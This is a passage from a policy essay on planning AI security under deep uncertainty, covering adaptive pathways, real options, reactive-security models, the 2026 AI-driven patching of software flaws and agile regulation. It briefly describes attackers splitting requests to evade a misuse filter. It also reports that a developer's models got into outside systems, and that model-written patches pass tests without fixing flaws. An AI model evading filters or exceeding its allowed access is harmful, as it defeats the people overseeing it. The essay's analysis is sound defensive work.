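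Irrecoverable losses, however, favor building at once. The example so far assumes that damage stops when the facility opens. Suppose a missed alarm also led to a theft with a lasting cost. With a year's warning and the better alarm, the undecided expert should switch to building at once if that cost exceeded about $147 million. A hostile state with a stolen frontier model could easily do more harm than that, although the developer might bear only part of it.

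### A dam that engineers can raise

Water planners have used similar calculations for real projects. In *Learning about climate change uncertainty enables flexible water infrastructure planning*, Fletcher, Lickley and Strzepek (2019) studied a proposed dam near Mombasa, Kenya. Climate models all project warming there, but some project more rainfall and others less. A reservoir of 80 million cubic meters would cost $76.5 million, and one of 120 million cubic meters would cost $99.2 million. Engineers could also design the smaller dam so that it could be raised later to hold as much as the larger one.

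The team modeled how planners would learn over time. They divided the century into 20-year periods and considered changes in rainfall from a 30% fall to a 30% rise. They worked out how each possible observation would change the forecast for the next period. An optimization program then found the cheapest decision in each period, given what planners would know by then. The team tested the resulting policy on 1,000 simulated climates.

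With a discount rate of 3% a year, planners following the policy built the flexible dam in 90% of the simulations, and in about nine out of ten of those they never raised it. Across a dry, a moderate and a wet future, the flexible dam's largest regret was $4 million, compared with $19 million for the large dam and $77 million for a small dam that could not be raised.

But without discounting, the policy chose the large dam in 80% of the simulations. The larger reservoir holds 50% more water for only 30% more money, so the extra capacity is often worth buying at the start. The team then assumed that demand would double and added a desalination plant, again without discounting. The flexible version did better in over 80% of these simulations, because engineers can expand a desalination plant in modules without paying much more overall.

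In *Learning and Flexibility for Water Supply Infrastructure Planning under Diverse Uncertainties*, Fletcher (2018) reports that flexible designs cut expected costs by 9% to 28% in three cases in Australia, Saudi Arabia and Kenya. These savings come from models in which planners notice when conditions change and act on it.

Most AI defenses probably resemble the desalination plant, because a program can hire testers or expand monitoring a little at a time. A secure building is more like the dam, since adding shielding to a finished shell is difficult and expensive. The Mombasa results also suggest that funders should examine their discount rate closely. A startup whose investors expect high returns will find delay attractive for financial reasons unrelated to the threat.

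### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI apply this reasoning to governments. They want governments to avoid overregulating AI for now while building the ability to regulate it well later. Their argument has four premises.

Transformative AI, defined as AI that causes a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, may arrive within ten years. This premise is assumed rather than argued for, but it only requires that arrival by then be a real possibility. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey is roughly compatible with it, though the survey asked about a somewhat different milestone.

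Nobody knows what AI will be able to do, what risks and benefits it will bring, or how best to respond, as the wide disagreement among experts suggests. This uncertainty makes it valuable to keep options open only if governments expect to learn more before they decide. Winter and Bullock partly provide for this by making information-gathering a top priority.

**A transformative technology with military uses will need some government oversight.** One argument for this premise is that hardly anyone would let private individuals buy nuclear weapons freely. The comparison is weaker for a general-purpose technology with mostly civilian uses, but the premise is only that some oversight is needed, which is hard to dispute.

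**Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight.** The argument depends most on this premise, because without it a government could wait. AISI's history supports it. If a government needs two to three years to build expertise and gets five months of warning, it has to start long before it knows what the expertise will be for.

An undated web preview by Winter and Bullock includes another premise, that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks. The April essay leaves this premise off its list. The argument doesn't need it, because someone who expects AI to be mostly harmful has at least as much reason to want competent regulators.

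Many of their proposals would place little burden on developers. These include reports to government, whistleblower protection, government testing, better security standards and higher pay for officials with technical skills. By their estimate, the Biden administration's proposed reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

They also want rules that officials can change quickly. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. If SB 1047 had become law, legislators would have had to pass another bill to update the threshold, whereas a regulator could have done it much faster.

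For the same reason, Winter and Bullock opposed a 2025 proposal to stop US states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so it would probably not have reversed the ban or replaced the state laws soon, and the policy would have been locked in. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal.

Their claim about spending is much less convincing. They write that governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on keeping options open. Even if a measure has a 95% chance of being wasted, they argue, a 5% chance of helping with such an important transition justifies the cost many times over. But that depends on how much the measure would help. A $1 billion program with a 5% chance of success breaks even only if success is worth $20 billion, and "some positive impact" could be worth far less. They also compare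 each measure with doing nothing, when the real alternative is usually another safety measure. Even if money is plentiful, skilled staff are scarce, so a weak program can take people away from a good one.

Critics could also object that regulators with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that elected officials can supervise regulators, and that testing models or hiring experts gives a government little power to abuse. They leave expanded emergency powers out of their proposals because of the danger of government abuse. Their reply is fairly strong for testing and hiring, but weaker for flexible rules, which work because officials can change them without going back to the legislature.

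A bigger gap is that Winter and Bullock don't specify when a government should move from preparing to acting. They accept that preparation won't be enough if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing, and that it will be mostly unnecessary if progress stalls. But a government that adopted their plan would still have to decide what counts as imminent. If it waited for everyone to agree, it might never authorize its regulator to act, however well prepared that regulator was.

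### Surviving the race

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper by Frelinger and Mueller (2026), applies option thinking to rivalry between states. Frelinger and Mueller worry that governments will race recklessly toward AGI because they believe the first country to reach it will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. The aim is to avoid disaster and keep the country's long-term options open.

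Missile submarines helped stabilize the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. A country whose submarines could survive a surprise attack had less reason to launch its own missiles at the first warning, so it could wait for better information. Similarly, a country that could withstand a rival's temporary lead in AI would have less reason to cut corners on safety.

This works only if a country can withstand such a lead. If the first state to develop AGI could quickly disable its rivals' defenses, resilience would give them little extra time. Rivals might also see new countermeasures as preparations for an attack. Still, resilience has some value in most of the less extreme futures, and much of it, such as backup power and protected data centers, would also help against ordinary attacks.

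### The price of keeping options open

An option needs upkeep because building permits expire, designs go out of date, and trained staff leave if they have nothing to do. In the facility example, upkeep that averaged more than $11 million would cancel the undecided expert's entire expected gain from staging.

Most options also go unused, as the Mombasa dam did in most simulations. An unused option can still have been worth the money, like fire insurance on a house that never burns down. But a funder may find it hard to defend years of spending on an unbuilt facility, and may cancel the option just before it is needed or start construction early to have something to show for the money. Sydney faced such choices with the desalination plant it planned during a drought.

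The more serious objection is that a funder can say it is "keeping our options open" when it is doing nothing. This is less of a problem with cheap, quick fixes, because in some models reacting to attacks works well for them. With slow projects, a funder can check whether it really holds an option by asking what it has paid for, which trigger would make it act, who has already approved the money and when the option expires. The expiry date is easy to overlook. The option to build a new site with a 24-month lead time expires two years before the site has to open, however good the signposts are.

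## Short-horizon iteration

If a misuse filter blocks too much or too little, the team that runs it can change it next week, so the team doesn't need a pathways map or an option with an expiry date. Short-horizon iteration runs a whole program this way. Its supporters argue that people learn more about a confusing problem by acting and correcting themselves than by analyzing it beforehand, and that long analysis can make planners confident about things they don't know.

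### From muddling through to iterative deployment

Lindblom (1959), in *The Science of "Muddling Through"*, imagined an official in charge of inflation policy. By the textbook method, the official would rank every relevant value, such as full employment and the protection of small savings, and then rate all possible policies against that ranking. Lindblom argued that this is feasible only for very simple problems. In practice, officials compare a few policies that differ slightly from the current one, pick one and expect to revise it soon. They also don't settle their values first, because people often learn what they would give up only by comparing concrete options.

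Small steps also limit the damage from mistakes, since officials can usually reverse a small change. The political scientist Yehezkel Dror objected in 1964 that muddling through works only if current policies are broadly satisfactory and the problem changes slowly. AI security in 2026 hardly met the second condition, because the threats changed every few months.

John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, developed a similar idea from air combat. In Boyd's loop, a pilot observes, orients, decides and acts, then starts again. A pilot who completes the loop faster than the opponent leaves the opponent responding to a situation that has already changed. Boyd thought the most important step was orientation, in which people interpret what they have seen, because acting quickly on a wrong interpretation only produces mistakes faster. Unlike Lindblom's official, Boyd's pilot faces an adversary who is also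 learning. A monthly cycle may be quick for a company and still too slow against attackers whose tools adjust within seconds of each failed attempt.

Software developers made short cycles routine. In 2001, seventeen of them wrote in the *Manifesto for Agile Software Development* that they valued responding to change over following a plan. Agile teams usually deliver working software every few weeks and use customers' reactions to decide what to build next. This suits software because a bad release is usually easy to replace.

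AI companies apply short-horizon iteration to model releases. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four steps between February and November 2019, starting with the smallest version, so that it could look for misuse before releasing the next. It later called this approach iterative deployment, and argued that society adapts better to a series of modest advances than to one big jump. But a company can withdraw a model only if the model runs on its own servers, so OpenAI could not have taken GPT-2 back from anyone who had downloaded it.

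### One full cycle

Suppose some customers of an AI developer have learned to get help with cyberattacks by splitting each request into harmless-looking pieces. The times below are invented.

1. The monitoring team notices the pattern after 6 days.
2. Analysts take 3 days to reproduce it and work out why the filter misses it.
3. Managers take 2 days to choose between retraining the filter and suspending accounts.
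4. Engineers spend 8 days retraining the filter and checking that it doesn't block ordinary customers.
5. They take 2 days to roll it out, first to a few customers and then to everyone.
6. The team waits 7 days for enough new requests to show whether the change worked.

The cycle takes 28 days. Managers would save one day by halving their deliberations, while faster retraining could save four. A team learns from its changes only if it completes the last step, which is tempting to skip.

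The time needed to resolve a single problem is the sum of the time spent at each stage. When problems arrive faster than people can deal with them, the slowest stage limits how many get resolved. If testers find 50 loopholes a week and engineers can fix 10, the backlog grows by 40 a week, and doubling the testers' output would not increase the number of fixes. After ten weeks, a new loophole joins a queue of 400 and waits 40 weeks.

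### How it differs from an adaptive plan

An adaptive plan also changes as evidence comes in, but its owners choose the signposts and responses in advance. For example, the developer might decide in January, with the board's approval, that only verified customers may use the model if more than 5% of planted attacks get past the filter. An iterating team would watch the same percentage but decide what to do only after it rose.

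A team that iterates can use a response that nobody had thought of a few months earlier, which is an advantage when attackers' methods change that quickly. But it has to decide how to respond in each cycle, perhaps a week before a profitable release, when an inconvenient result is easy to explain away.

A program can use both methods. The team could adjust its filter every week under a plan that specifies when a filter is no longer enough.

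### Letting attackers find the weak point

Economic models of security give iteration more formal support. Böhme and Moore (2010) ask whether it can be rational to let some attacks succeed. In their "iterated weakest link" model, a defender owns an asset worth $1 million that earns 5% each round. The defender can block each of 25 possible attacks with a separate defense. The defender knows what each defense costs but knows only roughly which attacks are cheapest to carry out. The attacker knows exactly, and uses the cheapest unblocked attack if it is profitable. Each successful attack costs the defender $25,000.

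The table compares a defender who must choose every defense at the start with one who can add more after seeing attacks. The uncertainty level measures how unsure the defender is about the attack costs. The return is the net gain as a percentage of security spending.

| Uncertainty | Fixed: defenses | Fixed: rounds with an attack | Fixed: return | Reactive: initial defenses | Reactive: rounds with an attack | Reactive: return |
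|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 51.5% | 11 | 0% | 51.5% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 31.2% | 9 | 6.1% | 52.8% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | None | 7 | 15.7% | 35.2% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | None | 3 | 32.7% | 18.9% |

With no uncertainty, both defenders block the 11 cheapest attacks and nobody attacks. With a little uncertainty, the fixed defender buys an extra defense as insurance, while the reactive one buys fewer and learns from attacks which others it needs. At high uncertainty, the fixed defender gives up because it can't tell which defenses would help, but the reactive defender still finds the asset worth defending because it can add defenses later.

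When British banks introduced PINs for card payments, fraud in shops fell as they expected. But criminals moved to foreign cash machines and to purchases without a card present much faster than the banks had foreseen. Many banks then began giving customers PIN readers for online payments.

The result depends heavily on how much each attack costs. At uncertainty level 1, the reactive strategy raises the share of rounds with an attack by 3.7 percentage points, which costs the defender an extra $925 a round on average. If each attack cost $1 million instead, the same strategy would cost an extra $37,000 a round, most of the $50,000 the asset earns. The model also assumes that the defender sees each attack and can fix the weakness by the next round. It counts only the defender's own losses, so Böhme and Moore accept that a government may still need to step in when the public bears part of the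 cost.

Reacting also works better if the defender prepares first. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the model to secure engineering before a product's release, which reduces the defender's uncertainty and raises the attacker's costs. This would move the defender up a row or two in the table. An AI developer therefore has a reason to test a new filter before launch, even if it plans to fix most problems afterward.

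### Learning from each attack

*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) proves a more general result. It models a company's systems as a network of steps an attacker can take, for example from a public web server to the customer database behind it. The defender divides a fixed budget among the steps, and spending money on a step makes it costlier for the attacker to use. In each round, the attacker can see how the defender has spent the budget and picks a route. The defender then learns which route the attacker picked.

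The defender starts out knowing none of the attack routes. After each attack, it gives more weight to the steps the attacker used, then divides its budget among all the steps it has seen so far according to their weights. This gradually shifts spending toward the steps that attackers favor without committing the whole budget to the latest attack.

The benchmark is the best fixed defense in hindsight, meaning the one division of the budget that would have worked best against the whole series of attacks. The theorem limits how much more the attacker can earn, on average, against the learning defender:

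extra attacker profit per round ≤ *B* × [√(ln *E* ÷ 2*T*) + (ln *E* + *k*) ÷ *T*]

*B* is the budget, *E* the number of steps, *T* the number of rounds and *k* a constant that depends on how hard the steps are to defend. The limit falls toward zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the attacker does. With ten steps and a *k* of 1, the limit is 58% of the budget after 12 rounds, 14% after 100 and about 4% after 1,000.

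These are worst cases, and a learning defender will often do better, but they still show why speed matters. A defender that faces one attack and makes one revision a month needs more than eight years to complete 100 rounds, but only a little over three months if both happen daily.

A defender who learns from attacks can even do better than one who plans ahead, if the planner misjudges what attackers want. Barth and colleagues describe a system with many equally exposed targets, only one of which is valuable to the attacker. A planner who doesn't know which one has to spread the budget evenly, while a learning defender can see where the attacks go and move money there.

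One weakness is the benchmark, the best fixed defense. This is a high standard if attackers keep using the same methods, but a much lower one if a new model changes those methods every few months. Barth and colleagues say a similar result holds against a planner who revises the defense a fixed number of times, which partly addresses this weakness.

The theorem also assumes that the defender survives each attack, detects it, and can move money freely. The most expensive AI defenses don't meet these conditions. A developer can move an analyst from filters to monitoring within days, but it can't easily recover money spent on a secure building to hire more analysts. A developer that followed the method literally would also spend nothing on defending a route to its model weights until an attacker had used it. Barth and colleagues advise against relying on reaction when an attack could be catastrophic,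 since the defender may not get another chance to apply what it learned.

Undetected attacks are just as much of a problem. A developer may not notice that its weights have been copied, because it still has the originals. Anthropic took about seven months to discover one of the incidents in which its own models got into outside systems, even though those models had left transcripts.

### What happened to software flaws in 2026

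Software repair is probably the best recent test of iteration, because AI suddenly made one stage of the cycle much faster. Microsoft kept up with its part of the work. In October alone, it released more fixes than in all of 2020, its previous record year, when it fixed 1,261 flaws (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). By November 10, it had released more than 5,100 fixes in 2026 (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*). A year earlier, it had averaged about 100 a month. Microsoft credits AI for much of the increase.

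Customers still have to install the fixes, and many companies first test them to make sure they don't break other software. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*, reports a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit. The NCSC wants systems connected to the internet to be patched within hours.

How much this delay matters depends on how fast attackers move. Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, analyzed 1,656 flaws in the US government's catalog of exploited vulnerabilities and found a median of 272 days from publication to confirmed exploitation. But a three-month repair cycle is too slow for the approximately 30% of flaws whose exploitation was confirmed within a month of publication, including 12.9% confirmed on the day of publication or earlier. The median may overstate how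 much time defenders have, because the catalog began only in 2021 and includes much older flaws, and because most of the data predate this autumn's AI-driven attacks.

The repair of open-source software, which anyone can use and inspect, went much worse. Volunteers maintain a lot of it. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Mythos Preview to find flaws, and it also searched open-source projects itself. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws in those projects, which on November 2 looked like this:

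| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by AI | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Critics cite a lower number of fixes. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that had been reported to maintainers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that Anthropic's total findings rose by nearly 12,000 between September 8 and November 2, while the number marked as fixed rose by only 15.

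Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains most of the gap between the two counts of patched flaws, 217 and 629. The larger count includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic, while the smaller includes only entries marked "fixed." Neither includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco found in their own products and quietly repaired. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Cornelißen runs a small flaw-finding service, so both have a commercial interest in the dispute. Even by the larger count, maintainers had patched only about 12% of the flaws reported to them.

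Human capacity limited the work both at Anthropic and among open-source maintainers. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that by October the company had identified more than 29,000 possible flaws but had been able to review only about 6,000. So it began offering maintainers scans whose results they could check themselves. This shifted work from Anthropic's reviewers to the maintainers, some of whom had asked the company in May to slow down.

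Checking reports can take up much of the time maintainers need for repairs. Of 34 published reports that the curl project received from Anthropic, its maintainers rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities, rated 6 as low severity, and had yet to assess 9. Outside firms had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but had reviewed only about a sixth of the total. Since late October, curl has asked people to report minor flaws publicly rather than confidentially, because of what it calls an "avalanche" of reports.

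Companies that repaired their own code did much better. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers of another Anthropic tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These companies didn't have to persuade a stranger that a flaw was real or wait for a volunteer to have time to fix it. Funders who want open-source software repaired faster should therefore probably pay maintainers before paying for more scanning.

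AI may eventually speed up repair as well. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two models to patch six serious flaws in a variety of ways. The models seldom closed every route of attack without changing how the software behaved. Some patches passed the tests but did not fix the underlying cause. This is weak evidence about what AI can repair today, because six difficult flaws are a small sample and stronger models have come out since, but the results are still a good reason to check that a patch works before counting the cycle as complete.

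The backlog is less alarming than its size suggests, because attackers exploit very few flaws. The technology site Clubic reported in November that the number of recorded flaws had more than doubled since 2025, but that the share attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%, by VulnCheck's count. Attackers had exploited two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) also finds that real attacks concentrate on a small group of high-impact flaws. A team that repairs those flaws first can do well despite a huge backlog, much as the reactive models predict.

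But if the number of flaws doubles and the share that attackers exploit stays the same, they exploit about twice as many. The share also leaves out attacks that nobody has noticed and recent flaws that attackers haven't exploited yet. It would be a mistake to treat the 1.4% as fixed when AI is making flaws easier to exploit.

### Agile regulation

Lawmakers have tried to bring short cycles into AI regulation. The British government's 2023 white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* asked existing regulators to apply five broad principles, at first without new legal duties, and promised to adjust the approach as evidence came in. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission update some technical limits without new legislation, including the amount of training computation above which the act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The act also requires member states to set up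 regulatory sandboxes, where companies test new AI systems under supervision. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires a state agency to recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether to update the law's main definitions.

Some rules that people call agile are closer to adaptive plans. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of AI medical devices get approval in advance for specific future changes, along with the tests each change must pass. Makers then don't need a new application for each of these changes, but the approval covers only changes they thought of beforehand.

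There is little evidence that any of these arrangements make AI safer. The best evidence on sandboxes comes from finance. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) found that companies raised about 15% more capital after joining the British financial regulator's sandbox. That suggests sandboxes help young companies attract investors, perhaps because a regulator's attention reassures them, but it doesn't show whether customers were better protected. Testing whether such arrangements make AI safer would require comparing the harm in similar companies or countries under quick and slow rules, which would be hard when serious incidents are rare and reporting is patchy.

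The argument for agile regulation therefore rests mostly on the known problems with slow rules, such as the training-cost threshold in SB 1047, which DeepSeek's cheap model would have made outdated within months. That is a decent reason to let regulators update technical details. But the slowest stage of updating a rule is often outside the regulator's control. California's agency can recommend a new definition every year, but legislators still have to pass it. If AI hacking capability doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between annual reviews.

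Frequent changes to standards also discourage work on defenses that take years to build. A developer will hesitate to spend two years building a secure site if the standard may change before the site opens. Regulators could avoid this by revising test methods and reporting forms every few months while giving several years' notice of changes to building standards. Companies would then know which investments were safe from quick revisions.

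## How far the methods have been used and tested

DMDU methods have been used longest in water and climate planning, where some agencies adopted them more than a decade ago. Even there, there is less evidence on whether the methods changed planners' decisions than on whether planners used them outside research projects. There is less still on whether the resulting plans were carried out, and almost none on whether they worked better than plans made with another method would have.

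### Many demonstrations, fewer plans

*Decision making under deep uncertainties* (Bonjean Stanton and Roelich, 2021) provides the most useful count. Its 26 searches for infrastructure cases published between 2010 and early 2020 returned 2,053 documents, including duplicates, of which 43 met the review's criteria. These described 37 cases, 28 of them about water. RDM was the most common method, with 19 cases. One case used info-gap theory, and none used Engineering Options Analysis.

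About 80% of the cases were research projects or demonstrations of how to apply a method. In the other seven or eight, an organization had commissioned the analysis or acted on it. The real number is probably higher, because the review left out documents in Dutch, and the Netherlands is one of the heaviest users of these methods. The review also didn't check whether the demonstrations influenced later decisions. But these gaps would have to be very large to change the overall finding.

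Haasnoot and colleagues reviewed the first decade of the pathways method. They started with 1,442 papers that cite at least one of three founding papers, and analyzed 238 of them in depth. Of these, 167 contained a case study. In 68 of the case studies, the researchers involved officials, residents or others with a stake in the decision, but this doesn't mean that anyone adopted the resulting plan.

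Only 18 of the 238 papers named indicators to monitor, and only 13 set trigger values, typically so that a model could generate pathways. Most of the papers therefore omit the step that makes a plan adaptive.

Governments and large agencies have also adopted these methods. The review lists official guidance in New Zealand, Britain, Denmark, Australia and the United States that includes pathways, and names the Netherlands and Bangladesh among the places that have applied the approach. RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study* describes how analysts used RDM to test the agency's long-range plan in hundreds of simulations, found three sets of conditions that would require significant changes, and proposed a way to monitor for them. However, a study of coastal adaptation that Haasnoot and colleagues cite found planning that resembled pathways in only 8 of 61 regions,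 mostly rich ones.

Cradock-Henry, Kirk and colleagues (2023) write in *Decisions, options, and actions in the face of uncertainty* that the field began with a small, closely connected group of researchers. They looked for peer-reviewed applications of pathways that described the process clearly enough for others to repeat, and found 49 published by May 2021. Of the 210 people who wrote these articles, 182 had contributed to only one, so many people outside the core group had tried the method by then.

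Schlumberger, Gold and colleagues (2026) report in *A review of tools and resources to support Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty* that uptake of these methods "remains limited," partly because the right material is hard to find. They used a survey of the field's mailing list to help compile a catalogue of 28 guides, games and other resources, and 16 software tools. Most of the guides introduce the ideas, and few explain the technical work. The catalogue should help analysts, but a lack of software is unlikely to be the main reason officials don't adopt adaptive plans.

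### What the methods do to people's choices

Researchers have seldom tested whether using scenarios changes people's judgment. Phadnis et al. (2017) found only three earlier experiments on scenario planning and managers' judgment, and all three used students. Two measured how scenarios affected people's confidence and reached opposite conclusions. In the third, people who used scenarios were less swayed by how a problem was framed and rated their own decisions more highly.

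*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) reports a more direct test. Participants had to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery with several objectives and a lot of uncertainty. Everyone used a computer tool that encouraged them to explore many options, but one group's tool presented scenarios and the other's presented forecasts, which were best-estimate probabilities according to the Center for Climate Systems Research's project description of the same name.

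Both groups explored the options in similar ways. The scenario group then chose robust strategies significantly more often, apparently because its members paid more attention to the worst cases. This is good evidence that the way analysts present uncertainty can change what people choose. It shows that the scenario group chose better only if we accept robustness as the goal. If the probabilities were accurate, people who focused on the worst case may have given up a lot of fish in ordinary years. A board deciding on a secure site could reasonably ask to see the same analysis presented both with probabilities and as scenarios.

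RAND tested its methods on people with real responsibilities at the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplied water to about 800,000 people in Southern California. *Presenting Uncertainty About Climate Change to Water-Resource Managers* (Groves, Knopman and colleagues, 2008) documents the workshops, whose participants included managers, technical staff, local elected officials and community representatives. The first three workshops compared traditional scenarios, probabilistic forecasts, and RDM with scenario discovery. *Long-Term Water Management Under Climate Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2008) gives these survey results for two of the approaches.

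| Statement | Traditional scenarios | Scenario discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Gives results that planners can use | Agree somewhat | Agree strongly |
| Shows how to improve the plan | Agree somewhat | Agree somewhat |
| Is easy to explain to decision makers | Agree somewhat | Disagree strongly |

The last row shows a serious problem for a method meant to help people with different beliefs agree. Managers who can't explain an analysis will find it hard to defend spending based on it, especially a few years later when the analysts have left.

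After a fourth workshop, on adaptive strategies, 35% of participants said the consequences of bad climate change now seemed more serious, 40% thought bad outcomes for the agency were more likely, and 75% had become more confident that the agency's planners could manage the effects. Support for early spending on water efficiency also rose. But there was no comparison group, participants were judging how far their own views had changed, and RAND had produced the analysis it was evaluating. The rise in confidence is also hard to interpret, because it doesn't show whether the planners had improved.

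Lempert reports that the work helped the agency decide to invest more in efficiency early on and to monitor results. This is one of the clearer cases of a DMDU analysis affecting a decision, although the agency already expected saved water to cost less than imported water and might have made the investment anyway.

An analysis can also push people away from adaptive plans. Haasnoot and colleagues describe a case in which planners came to understand the uncertainty better and then used it to justify a fixed solution. They believed the law limited what they could do, had no experience with pathways, and didn't want to prescribe future actions that might be hard to enforce.

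### Why plans stall

In *Putting adaptive planning into practice*, Malekpour and Newig (2020) compared 40 real-world cases with an ideal adaptive process and concluded that practice was "far from ideal." Haasnoot and colleagues write that "few pathways once developed have been fully implemented" anywhere in the world. Their admission deserves a lot of weight because they helped create the pathways method and would presumably prefer to report success.

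But full implementation is a strange standard for a plan that runs to 2100. If the second measure isn't due until 2050, nobody can have fully implemented the plan by 2024, however well it is going. A fairer test is whether planners took each step when it was due and kept monitoring the signposts in between.

Haasnoot and colleagues give three reasons for the poor record:

- Most official planning instruments expect a fixed plan, and a pathway is hard to fit into them.
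- Officials don't like to leave builders and landowners unsure which rules will apply later.
- Property interests want quick profits, and the politicians who approve projects face election before the benefits of waiting appear.

US courts have rejected some adaptive water plans, even though the law allows such plans, because the agencies had not specified how they would meet their legal duties. A plan that sets its triggers and responses in advance should have a better chance in court than one that only commits the agency to reviewing the situation, since a judge can see what the agency will do and when.

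Malekpour and Newig tested which conditions were associated with adaptive planning across their 40 cases. Their results support having a dedicated coordinating body, funding that outlasts the normal budget cycle, and teams from several disciplines that challenge each other's assumptions. They also recommend judging success by long-term benefits rather than quick fixes. With so few cases, it is hard to separate causes from symptoms. A capable government may both secure long-term funding and run its programs well, which would make the funding look more important than it is.

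Analysts create some of the difficulty themselves. Bonjean Stanton and Roelich found that in all of their cases, analysts described the problem without considering the organization's own objectives and culture. This can lead them to recommend options the organization would never accept. The methods also take so much time and expertise that outsiders mostly apply them for managers.

El-Taliawi and Goyal (2026), in *The Politics of Policy Robustness*, suspect that the features meant to keep a plan adaptive can make it rigid. Officials may play down a trigger to keep a policy stable. People who benefit from the current measure may organize to defend it, and the money and staff committed to one pathway make the others harder to choose. Opponents may use a scheduled review to throw out the whole policy.

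This argument is plausible and comes from general theories of how policy changes. El-Taliawi and Goyal then examined 312 publications on adaptive and robust policy and found almost no explicit use of those theories, which shows that researchers have rarely studied the politics of adaptive plans. We can't infer from this how often officials ignore triggers, which a funder would most like to know.

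AI developers avoid some of these barriers. They don't answer to voters, and their boards can approve money several years ahead without changing any planning law. But they probably face more commercial pressure than a water agency does, because a competitor can take their customers while they wait for a safeguard. Governments and foundations that fund AI safety face the full budget problem, since a three-year grant can end before the plan reaches its first trigger.

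### Comparing the methods in simulation

Researchers can use simulation to run several methods on the same problem and compare the results without the influence of politics. Kwakkel, Haasnoot and Walker (2016) did this with an imaginary river, the Waas, in *Comparing Robust Decision-Making and Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways for model-based decision support*.

The team found that the two methods complement each other. RDM was good at showing when a plan would fail and what planners would have to trade off, but gave little guidance on fixing it. Pathways filled that gap, because planners could schedule a later measure for each weakness that RDM had found. RDM also required the analysts to make many choices, so two competent teams could end up with different plans. The team's version of pathways relied on an optimization program that searched the possible plans more thoroughly but needed more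 computing.

Haasnoot and Walker had both helped to develop pathways, so the finding that the method is a useful addition to RDM isn't surprising. It still makes sense, because the two methods serve different purposes. An AI program could use RDM to learn that its site plan fails if attackers arrive before month 20, and then use a pathway to decide what to install in the meantime.

Kwakkel and colleagues also summarize earlier comparisons. Hall and colleagues in 2012 and Matrosov and colleagues in 2013 compared RDM with info-gap theory, and both found that the methods reached fairly similar but not identical results by quite different routes. In another 2013 study, Matrosov and colleagues found that RDM and an economic optimization method from the British water industry gave quite different results. Roach and colleagues later found substantial differences between the plans that info-gap theory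 and robust optimization produced.

The choice between RDM and info-gap theory may therefore matter less to planners than whether they look for a robust plan or the cheapest one. The comparisons can't show which aim is right, because each method does well by its own standard.

These studies also compare formal methods only with each other, omitting the most important alternative here, a competent team that uses short-horizon iteration. Such a team is hard to simulate because the modelers would have to specify in advance how it comes up with new ideas. Practical experience doesn't supply the missing evidence either. Ecologists have long used adaptive management, in which managers treat each policy as an experiment and revise it as they learn. Some ecologists call it well established, while others say that successes are rare.

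### A partial test of review and correction

RAND's work for the Inland Empire agency comes closest to a test of review and correction. *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) compares nine versions of the agency's plan in 200 scenarios that run to 2040. A version failed in a scenario if the combined cost of supplying water and covering shortages exceeded $3.75 billion, about 20% above the cost the agency expected if all its planning assumptions held.

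| Version of the plan | Scenarios in which it failed |
|---|---|
| Current plan, never changed | About 120 of 200 |
| Current plan, with updates when reserves fall too low | About 30 of 200 |
| All improvements made at once | Almost none |

In the second version, the simulated agency reviewed its five-year average supply reserves every five years, starting in 2015. If the average fell below a set level, the agency added efficiency measures and captured more stormwater. Updating the plan by this simple rule removed about three-quarters of the failures.

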